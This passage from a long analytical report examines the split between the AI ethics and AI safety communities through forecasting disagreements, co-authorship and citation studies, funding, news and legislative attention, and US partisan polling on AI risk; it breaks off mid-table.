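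The skeptics didn't seem to care less about catastrophe, either. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die than to a 25% chance. Nora and Erik would agree, because both figures are high enough to justify the catastrophe programme. Forecasts that are far apart lead to different priorities only if the probability at which people would change their minds lies between them.

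Much of the disagreement came from how each side thought about the future in general. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the skeptics wanted demonstrations. Cronin's objection to Bostrom was similar. A standard of evidence affects every forecast a person makes, though it is neither a moral value nor a forecast itself, so one more finding is unlikely to resolve a disagreement about it.

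### What newer forecasts add

The collaboration followed a larger tournament in 2022, in which experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for four months. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts had given 8.6%. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were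 about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had no clear relationship with how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. The results therefore count against the skeptics' expectations of slow progress, but they don't show whose forecast for 2100 deserves more trust.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed experts and superforecasters in May and June 2026 about AI's consequences under different rates of progress. The median expert saw a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow until 2030, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. The two groups largely agreed about smaller disasters. Experts saw a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and superforecasters saw a 70% chance. When they explained their forecasts,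 some expected such events to prompt protective rules before anything worse happened and others did not, which is a causal disagreement about how societies respond to warnings.

Different beliefs about cause and effect also seem to divide economists and other experts on how AI will affect jobs and growth in the near term. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that these experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

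### Could culture be shaping the forecasts?

None of this shows where people's forecasts come from. Koçak and colleagues say they study the reasons people give, which may differ from the private reasoning behind an opinion. If identity-protective cognition shapes people's forecasts, an apparent disagreement about forecasts could really be about values.

Some findings fit this possibility. On the podcast, executives and engineers from industry were less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions about AI. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the best predictors of whether participants would change their forecasts was whether their peers did. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarizes the mathematician Robert Aumann's proof that rational people who start with identical beliefs cannot disagree once their current estimates and their rationality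 are common knowledge among them. The forecasters knew a great deal about one another's estimates and still disagreed, so they probably began with different assumptions, and culture is one source of assumptions.

Each finding also has a more innocent explanation. People in industry may know things about the technology that academics don't, and people who fear AI may avoid working there. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks participants would follow their peers mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new information has appeared. Different starting assumptions may come from training or experience rather than loyalty. The skeptics' forecast for the next thousand years is also hard to explain as a show of loyalty, since people who wanted to signal that AI is harmless would be unlikely to give a 30% chance of disaster.

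People can revise a forecast in response to evidence even if they first picked it up from their group. A doctor whose teachers taught her to distrust a drug may still prescribe it after a good trial shows that it works. The cultural explanation rules out agreement only if people also refuse to change their minds when the evidence arrives. The adversarial collaboration offers a rare chance to test this, because its participants recorded in advance how much the answers to their cruxes would change their views. In 2030, researchers can compare those predictions with the participants' actual views.

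## How the research communities became separate

People in AI ethics and AI safety mostly have different colleagues, which matters if colleagues influence one another's forecasts, as the adversarial collaboration suggested. They come from different disciplines, publish in different places and get funding from different foundations. Two large studies of published papers find that the communities rarely work together or discuss each other's ideas, although some of the measured separation comes from how the studies sorted papers and authors.

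### Two routes into the field

Roytburg and Miller trace AI ethics partly to critical theory and applied ethics, and AI safety to philosophers who worried about machines more intelligent than people. When a system does harm, safety researchers tend to suspect that its designers gave it the wrong objective, while ethics researchers tend to suspect that it has reproduced an old inequality. The two fields also use different methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that participatory work with the people a system affects was almost absent from safety papers, and that most techniques for tracing the computations inside a neural network appeared only in safety papers.

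AI ethics found a home in universities. Since 2018 it has had two academic conferences, FAccT and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference to itself, partly because universities were slow to accept it. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until recently most academics considered the field "very fringe". (Transformer is a news outlet that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety.)

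Safety researchers therefore built their own institutions. They post findings on the online forum LessWrong, train newcomers in mentoring programmes such as MATS, and work at nonprofits or AI companies. Many also think journals and conferences are too slow for a technology that could become dangerous within a few years. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish there, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

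*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical computer science student who wants to know whether her work will do harm. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows debates on online forums and decides to make a career of reducing AI risk. She ends up building language models at a technology company and reading safety papers from the forums in her spare time. If she had joined a reading group on algorithmic discrimination, she might have gone to the FAccT conference instead. Either way, she would have few occasions to meet people from the other community, even if she never avoided them.

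### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure this separation. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They drew up 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking", and 102 for ethics, such as "algorithmic bias". They kept papers that matched at least one keyword, then used a language model to discard those that were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

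Each paper's score was the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list. Papers that scored 1 counted as purely safety, those that scored 0 as purely ethics, and the 9.5% in between as mixed. The researchers gave each author the same kind of score, based on all of that author's papers. They then linked every pair of authors who had written a paper together, leaving out the 78% of authors with only one paper in the collection.

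Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of the ties in a network of safety and ethics authors joined people from the same side, a measure known as homophily.

To interpret that figure, it helps to know what chance would produce. The network had 1,233 authors who were purely safety and 1,003 who were purely ethics, or 2,236 in total. If these people had paired up at random, the expected homophily would have been

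(1,233 / 2,236)² + (1,003 / 2,236)² ≈ 0.304 + 0.201 = 0.505,

or about 51%.

This calculation leaves out the other 2,328 authors, 51% of the network, who matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they counted these mixed authors. The 83.1% cannot all be collaborations between people who focus exclusively on one field, as they describe it. Purely safety and purely ethics authors can never have written a paper together, because neither group has a paper with a keyword from the other's list, so homophily would be 100% if only pure authors counted.

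Roytburg and Miller probably assigned every mixed author to one side, judging by two other percentages, perhaps according to which keywords were more common in that person's work. Among ties that involve a safety author, 73.5% are with another safety author. For ethics authors, the equivalent figure is 68.2%. If there were 100 ties between the two sides, there would therefore be about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics. Same-side ties would then make up 491 of 591, or 83.1%, which matches the published figure.

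On these figures, safety authors account for about 55% of the ends of ties, so random mixing would again put about 51% of ties within the same group. The real network is then about two-thirds of the way from that level to complete separation. That is a lot of separation, but many people on each side have also used the other side's vocabulary. Some of them may have done so by accident, because the safety list includes general words such as "testing" and "validation".

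The method also builds in some homophily. When two people write a paper together, its keywords count towards both their scores, so co-authors will often land on the same side even if they have no preference for working with people on their own side. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, which does not remove this effect. Labelling people by their university departments, or by work they did before they met, would remove it. Large teams also count heavily, since a paper with 20 authors creates 190 ties and a paper with two creates one.

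### The people in the middle

Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5% were on 88.1%. According to the summary of their findings, 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the detailed figures are about authors.

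They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers. Yet when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the top 1% still accounted for 52.9% of the chains and the top 5% for 86.4%. People with many co-authors lie on most of the short chains through a network like this one, whichever two groups the chains connect, so most of the concentration has little to do with safety and ethics.

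Removing the best-connected authors from the network gives better evidence of their importance. The share of ties that link the two sides fell from 16.9% to 14.2% without the top 100 authors and to 9.3% without the top 400, so these authors account for a disproportionate share of the ties between the sides.

The study also measured the share of author pairs connected by a chain of at most five ties. It was 16.9% for pairs with one author from each side, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. But it was 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors and 23.6% for pairs of safety authors, so an ethics researcher was slightly less likely to be connected in this way to another ethics researcher than to a safety researcher. In this network, AI ethics looks like scattered small groups rather than a closed camp.

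### Mostly ignoring each other

Researchers who never write together may still read and respond to each other's work, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what papers contain. The 1,775 ethics papers they examined are the proceedings of the two ethics conferences from 2018 to July 2025. The 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and some had not been peer reviewed.

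A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and on integration. Engagement measured how directly the paper addressed the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. Integration measured how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Counting 3 and 4 as high on each scale gives four modes of engagement. The table omits 19 papers whose full text was not online.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Treatment of the other field | Papers | Share |
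|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Ignores it or mentions it in passing | 3,373 | 95.4% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | Includes its concerns without discussing its positions | 72 | 2.0% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Discusses differences and looks for joint work | 59 | 1.7% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Tries to discredit it | 32 | 0.9% |

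Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from AI ethics. Some argued that people who fear losing control of AI assume the technology works better than it often does. This imbalance is consistent with Häggström's impression that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Safety papers were more likely to mention the other field (40% did, compared with 25% of ethics papers), but usually only in passing.

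Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scores cannot detect a refusal. A paper on how a robot can explore a room safely would score low on both scales because the dispute has nothing to do with it. The papers' topics suggest that such cases are common. About 20% of the disengaged papers were about making systems robust against errors and attacks, which none of the bridging or confrontational papers covered. Moral reasoning and learning from human preferences each came up in about a third of the bridging and confrontational papers and a tenth of the disengaged ones. Researchers seem to engage with the other field mainly when their subject raises the question of whose values an AI system should follow.

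Ignoring another field can waste effort, even without hostility. Both communities, for instance, study how to explain an AI system's decisions. Transformer reports a related complaint from language-processing researchers that newcomers to interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) keep reinventing existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues.

The language model's judgements are a weakness of the study. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 only after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

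The main result probably holds. The 272 papers included all 172 that the model had first placed in the three rare modes, but only 100 of those it had classed as disengaged. Even if the model was right about all 100, it could plausibly have been wrong about up to 3% of the other disengaged papers, or roughly 100. More than 92% of papers would still be disengaged. The split among the rare modes is much less certain, because reclassifying ten papers would change it noticeably.

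The two studies also chose their sources differently. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, which excluded much of AI safety's output. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included safety preprints but took ethics papers from only two conferences. As a result, they missed ethicists who publish in law or sociology journals and counted any safety paper at FAccT as ethics. Both studies found little contact despite these differences, which makes the finding more credible, though neither covered forums or social media.

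### Separate money

Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, dominates the funding of AI safety. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders expected to give about $1.85 billion in total for the year, with some of the money counted twice, and Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of that total.

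None of the ten foundations behind Humanity AI, a large fund on the other side, is on that list. Omidyar Network (2025) announced that the foundations would spend $500 million over five years to give communities beyond Silicon Valley a say in AI's future. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, and Data & Society among the first recipients. Spread evenly, the fund comes to $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, and it also covers education, journalism and the arts. This comparison exaggerates the funding gap between the communities, because universities and governments also pay for research on present harms.

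Funders can keep fields apart by excluding some kinds of work. Manifund notes that Coefficient Giving's call for founders of new safety organisations automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Someone with a plan to audit hiring software would have to seek funding elsewhere and would meet a different set of grant recipients. A little money does go from one field to the other. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, gave $1.95 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to bring the two fields together.

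Funding has probably reinforced the separation more than it created it. By 2018, years before the recent surge in grants, AI ethics had its two conferences and AI safety had its own research institutes. Grant records would allow a better test. If people who narrowly won a safety grant later coauthored papers with fewer ethics researchers than people who narrowly missed one, that would show that funding contributes to the separation.

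### Different people

The communities may also attract different people. Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, found that among leading authors in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, women were 34% of the 150 who worked on fairness, bias or ethics and 18% of the 600 who worked on other topics. Tint suggests that people who suffer from a field's lack of diversity are drawn to study fairness, and that students then follow role models who resemble them. This cycle could sustain a gap long after its original cause had gone.

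That comparison is with the rest of language research, not with AI safety. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) sampled AI researchers in general, and 10% of them were women. If AI safety resembles that sample, the gender difference between the communities is large, but it still cannot explain who coauthors papers with whom. Suppose the two sides are equal in size, with 34% women in ethics and 10% in safety, and that people write only with others of their own gender, regardless of topic. About 54% of coauthor ties would then join people on the same side, barely more than the 50% expected by chance and far below 83.1%. Gender may still affect who feels welcome at a conference, or whose warnings people take seriously.

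### Closed groups or ordinary specialists?

In Douglas's grid-group theory, a strong group takes up much of its members' lives and has a clear boundary. Separate research networks are not enough to meet this definition. Chemists and historians, for example, seldom write papers together, but neither group is a sect.

AI safety has some of these features. Transformer describes researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who share funders, offices and friends, and in some circles live only with one another. To join the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, people must earn the trust of existing members, even if they work on alignment professionally. But some of this is ordinary convenience. One researcher told Transformer that it was easier to hire someone he knew than to vet a stranger, and professors do the same.

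AI ethics may be just as close-knit, but there is less evidence either way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that scholars have begun to study AI safety as a community but have done little similar work on AI ethics. The co-authorship network shows no sign of a strong group, since ethics researchers are poorly connected even to one another. But co-authorship is a poor guide to friendship or loyalty, and people who never write together may still sign the same open letters.

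Douglas also expects rival cultures to accuse each other of moral failure. Fewer than one paper in a hundred does anything like this, so the published research looks much more like ordinary specialisation than a clash of cultures. The theory fits the open letters and the social life of AI safety better, but even there the fears may have come before the group, as with Friends of the Earth.

Researchers could find out how unusual the separation is by applying Roytburg and Miller's method to two neighbouring fields whose researchers are not in dispute, such as privacy and robustness. If homophily there were also around 80%, specialisation would be enough to explain the figure for ethics and safety, but if it were closer to 60%, something else would have to be keeping the two communities apart.

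## Does fear of extinction displace concern about present harms?

The distraction hypothesis is that attention to catastrophic risk reduces attention to near-term harms. Its individual version concerns what people worry about, and its institutional version concerns what foundations fund, journalists cover and legislators regulate. The best experiments count against the individual version. The evidence on the institutional version is much weaker, although many of the critics' complaints are about institutions.

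### A finite pool of worry

The individual version applies an older idea called the finite pool of worry, which holds that people have limited mental and emotional energy, so growing anxiety about one threat leaves less for others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* contrasts this with the idea that experiencing one danger makes people more alert to others.

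Researchers could compare the two ideas during the COVID-19 pandemic. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020 for *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021). They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents saw climate change as a bigger threat than COVID-19. Other researchers found that climate worry fell during the pandemic and during armed conflicts. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of such research, describes the evidence as mixed.

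Neither result applies directly to AI, because climate change and COVID-19 are separate problems, whereas near-term harms and catastrophic risk come from the same technology and often from the same companies. A frightening story about AI's future could make people warier of the AI they already use.

### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) directly tested whether fear of extinction displaces individuals' concern about present harms, using three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

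In each study, one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate risks or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the tone would be the same across topics.

Participants then rated existential risks and immediate risks separately, so both ratings could rise. In Study 1, they rated capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up two things, so in Study 2 they asked instead about likelihood (whether the problem would occur within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). Study 3 included all three measures. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings.

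| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| Capability, existential risks | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

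The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose slightly. If people had a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and some results will look striking by chance in that many tests, so they also calculated stricter p-values to correct for this. After the correction, the rise in Study 1 is still clear, but the smaller rises in Study 3 could be due to chance. Participants in Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

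The awkward result is from Study 2, where people who had just read about extinction gave ratings 0.42 points lower for how much immediate harms would matter, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. The stricter p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The ratings may have fallen simply because a biased algorithm seems less serious when compared with human extinction.

The fall did not recur in Study 3, where the estimate was a rise of 0.11 points. The ordinary p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of nearly 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is hard to reconcile with Study 3. The simple average of the two studies is a fall of roughly 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. A large effect on perceived impact therefore looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

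The headlines may also have changed how people rank the two concerns. If the five-point capability ratings are used as a measure of concern, concern about catastrophic risk rose by 0.10 points more than concern about near-term harms in Study 1 and by 0.13 points more in Study 3. The gap between them narrowed even though concern about near-term harms did not fall. These shifts are small and may be due to chance, but a critic who cares about priorities could fairly point to them.

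Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments cannot show the effect of years of coverage. The data also date from February to June 2024, when the AI systems people knew were much weaker than today's. No direct replication seems to have appeared since. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as contested whether fear of extinction distracts from present harms, especially in agenda-setting, funding and regulation.

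The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* draws a broader conclusion from the experiments, citing them as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

### How concern can grow while attention shrinks

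Survey respondents can rate one danger higher without rating another lower, but institutions have to divide limited time and money. Suppose a legislative committee holds twelve hearings on AI a year and divides them in proportion to its members' concern. The members rate their concern about near-term harms at 8 and about catastrophic risk at 4, so the two topics get eight hearings and four. After a wave of warnings, the ratings rise to 8.5 and 6. Near-term harms now get only seven hearings, even though the members worry about them more than before.

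The opposite can happen too. If warnings about extinction persuade the committee to hold fifteen hearings instead of twelve, near-term harms get about nine of them. Whether near-term harms lose hearings depends on how much the total grows, and no survey of individual worry can measure that.

People can also pay less attention to a problem without becoming less concerned about it. Concern about climate change held up among Evensen and colleagues' respondents in 2020, but *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites evidence that people discussed it less online during the pandemic and paid less attention to news about it. A few hundred legislators, officials and grant-makers set most of the AI agenda, and a lobbyist could change their priorities without affecting what the public fears.

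### What critics say happened

AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group that investigates automated decisions, has made some of the most detailed institutional complaints. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to the resources and political access of people who put extinction first. They cite the $336 million that Coefficient Giving had directed to safety research and a fellowship it used to place a technology adviser with US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

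Loi and colleagues trace the problem to calculations that count future generations. They argue that no present harm can match the resulting figures, and that rights and dignity don't fit into such calculations. They conclude that the two concerns cannot share an agenda fairly while funders reason this way.

Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, goes further in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He argues that AI companies fight regulation by directing attention to future harm, whereas tobacco companies did so by casting doubt on the evidence of harm. His main evidence is a sequence of events in Europe. A 2021 European Commission document did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning in a speech and seconds later praised voluntary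 rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

The order of events suggests a link, but companies had reasons to lobby against the AI Act whether or not anyone mentioned extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises this objection more generally. The distraction argument relies on claims that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate policy debates and turns discussion towards the future. Each claim needs evidence that the effect occurs and that talk of extinction causes it. Executives in many industries favour self-regulation, and a longer list of dangers should strengthen the case for regulating now. This is a good reply to the claim that extinction warnings created the industry's influence, but the warnings could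 still have helped an already influential industry.

Even if fear of extinction did displace concern about present harms, that would not show that anyone had made a mistake. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) responds to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. Someone who accepts this and thinks extinction is fairly likely may want some money and time shifted to preventing it. Price favours working on both kinds of risk together, partly because he thinks having separate specialists wastes resources.

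### Money

Bristow and colleagues found that people in AI safety sometimes deny that their field has more resources than AI ethics. That denial is now hard to defend, at least for philanthropic funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated about $34 million in 2025, 86% of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, and Coefficient Giving's grants are much larger. By comparison, the European AI & Society Fund, which supports public-interest groups in Europe, announced €10 million from 18 funders.

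Safety funding displaces near-term work only if that work would have received more money without it, so an imbalance alone doesn't show displacement. Coefficient Giving probably wouldn't have provided that money. It grew out of an effective altruist project and, Manifund reports, by default donates its stakes in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. Its AI safety grants may therefore take more money from malaria nets than from audits of hiring software.

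Money for near-term harms has also grown. The foundations behind Humanity AI announced their fund in October 2025, more than two years after the extinction statement (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*). Perhaps alarm about AI helped raise this money, or perhaps the foundations would have given more without competition from catastrophic risk. Displacement is more plausible where both fields draw on the same budget. Loi and colleagues mention one possible case, the UK's Alignment Project, which governments help to fund.

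### News coverage

Extinction takes up a small part of the news about AI's harms. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to classify the harms in 16,312 of the English-language articles they had collected from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks such as job loss and political manipulation appeared in 50.6% of the articles, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. Existential risk appeared in 7.24%, compared with 13.0% for discrimination alone.

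Even if every article on existential risk had replaced one about a present harm, the loss would have been about 7% of this coverage. However, the model made many classification errors, and the collection is missing many articles behind paywalls. A count of articles also doesn't measure prominence, and one front-page warning from Geoffrey Hinton may influence legislators more than a dozen short reports on faulty software.

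The results depend heavily on the choice of categories. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers sorted 12,385 articles from six countries by a different scheme. In the United States, 20.0% of articles covered failures of AI system safety, almost the same share as covered discrimination and toxic content (20.2%). But the safety category includes both chatbots with weak guardrails and human extinction, so the figure cannot show how much attention extinction received.

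### Laws and hearings

Neither present harms nor catastrophic risks clearly get more attention in American federal documents about AI. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 enacted and proposed documents from January 2020 to January 2026. The table gives its counts for some of the risks on each side.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all documents | Documents with detailed measures |
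|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 12.7% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5.3% | 7 |

In the collection's documents, discrimination comes up more than twice as often as AI that pursues its own goals, the central danger in AI safety, but less often than dangerous capabilities. Inequality and worse jobs get very little attention. The collection leaves out general laws, such as those that already ban discrimination in hiring, so it probably understates the protection against near-term harms. A language model labelled the documents, and MIT, which hosts the underlying project, warns that the model tends to overstate what they cover.

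Senators also spent time on present harms. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) lists six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. One was about journalism and another was about election deepfakes. The other four had general titles such as "Principles for Regulation".

State legislatures have passed far more laws on other AI issues than on catastrophe. Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026) counts 109 AI laws that states enacted by 1 July. At least a dozen of this year's new laws concern chatbots, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), whereas Illinois was only the third state to pass a law aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law after opposing similar ones. A critic might infer that companies find such laws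 easy to comply with, though the Illinois law requires outside audits from 2028.

All these counts show how much attention each danger received, but not how much near-term harms would have received if nobody had warned of extinction. A monthly count of news stories and bills before and after the spring of 2023 would be better evidence about displacement, although the release of GPT-4 that March would complicate the comparison.

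A better test would use the fellowship that placed an adviser with Heinrich. Researchers could compare congressional offices that received a fellow with offices that asked for one but did not get it, counting the bills on discrimination, surveillance and jobs that each office sponsored before and after. If the offices with fellows began to sponsor fewer of these bills than the others, that would be good evidence of displacement. If they sponsored just as many and added bills on catastrophic risk, the fellows would have enlarged the agenda.

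## How party politics divides concern about AI

Party leaders can influence how much their supporters worry about AI and which of its dangers get hearings and laws. In 2023, American liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to fear that AI would end humanity, but by September 2026 liberals were much more likely to. The timing suggests that leaders contributed to this gap, although liberal voters seem to have become alarmed before most Democratic leaders did. The parties' supporters still want many of the same things from AI policy, and there is little sign that they disagree about whether near-term harms or catastrophic risk matters more.

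### How an issue acquires sides

When a technology is new, most people have no settled view of it and neither party has a position. Then party leaders take opposing sides. Once voters learn their party's position, many adopt it, out of loyalty or because they trust their leaders' judgement.

Experiments on other subjects show that such signals can change opinions. Ma and Miles (2025) invented a US free trade agreement and randomly varied which party respondents thought supported it. People liked the agreement less if their own party opposed it or the other party supported it, so a party can put its opponents' voters off a policy just by supporting it.

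The parties can also divide over AI without anyone changing their mind about it, if people switch parties. Suppose there are 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, and half of each group fears AI. If ten worried Republicans become Democrats and ten unworried Democrats become Republicans, 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans will fear AI. Such switching probably explains little of the recent change, because few people care enough about AI to change parties over it. In a 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

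AI was slow to become a partisan issue. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, and on debates over AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. It found broad support for AI policy in both parties. Neither party had claimed the issue, and legislators often deferred to academics and other nonpartisan experts. Sponsors could also choose which policy area to put a bill in. For instance, a rule about algorithms may be less contentious in insurance law than in a debate about policing.

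The agreement may have been weaker than these findings suggest, since only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part and the case studies covered only bills that passed. Jacobson and her colleagues conclude that the agreement weakened as AI became attached to subjects the parties already fought over, lobbyists became better organised, and legislators moved from mild measures to stricter ones.

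Republican and Democratic local officials in the US were still moving closer together on AI regulation in 2023. According to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), the share of Republican officials who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 43% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, while the Democratic share rose from 75% to 84%. This halved the gap, though the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

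### When voters moved apart

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

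The 2023 gap between liberals and conservatives was too small to mean much. YouGov (2023) found 46% of all adults concerned in April and 43% in November, so the result can vary by a few points within months. The later gap is much too large for such variation to explain, and almost all of it comes from liberals, whose concern rose by 19 points. Politics may have affected conservatives too, because AI became far more capable over those three years and might have alarmed them as well if nothing had reassured them.

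Republicans used to be more worried than Democrats on a milder question, whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, compare Pew Research Center surveys that included this question. The share of Democrats who were more concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. Among Republicans, it fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, to 50%. Republicans' greater concern in the older surveys fits an earlier finding by Noah Castelo and Adrian Ward that conservatives were more averse to AI.

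The table compares Pew's figures with later ones. The October 2025 figures are from a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults, which Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) report in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. The next two rows are from YouGov (2026) and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The last row is from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, which Labow (2026) summarizes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

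| Date | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 46% | 59% | −13 |
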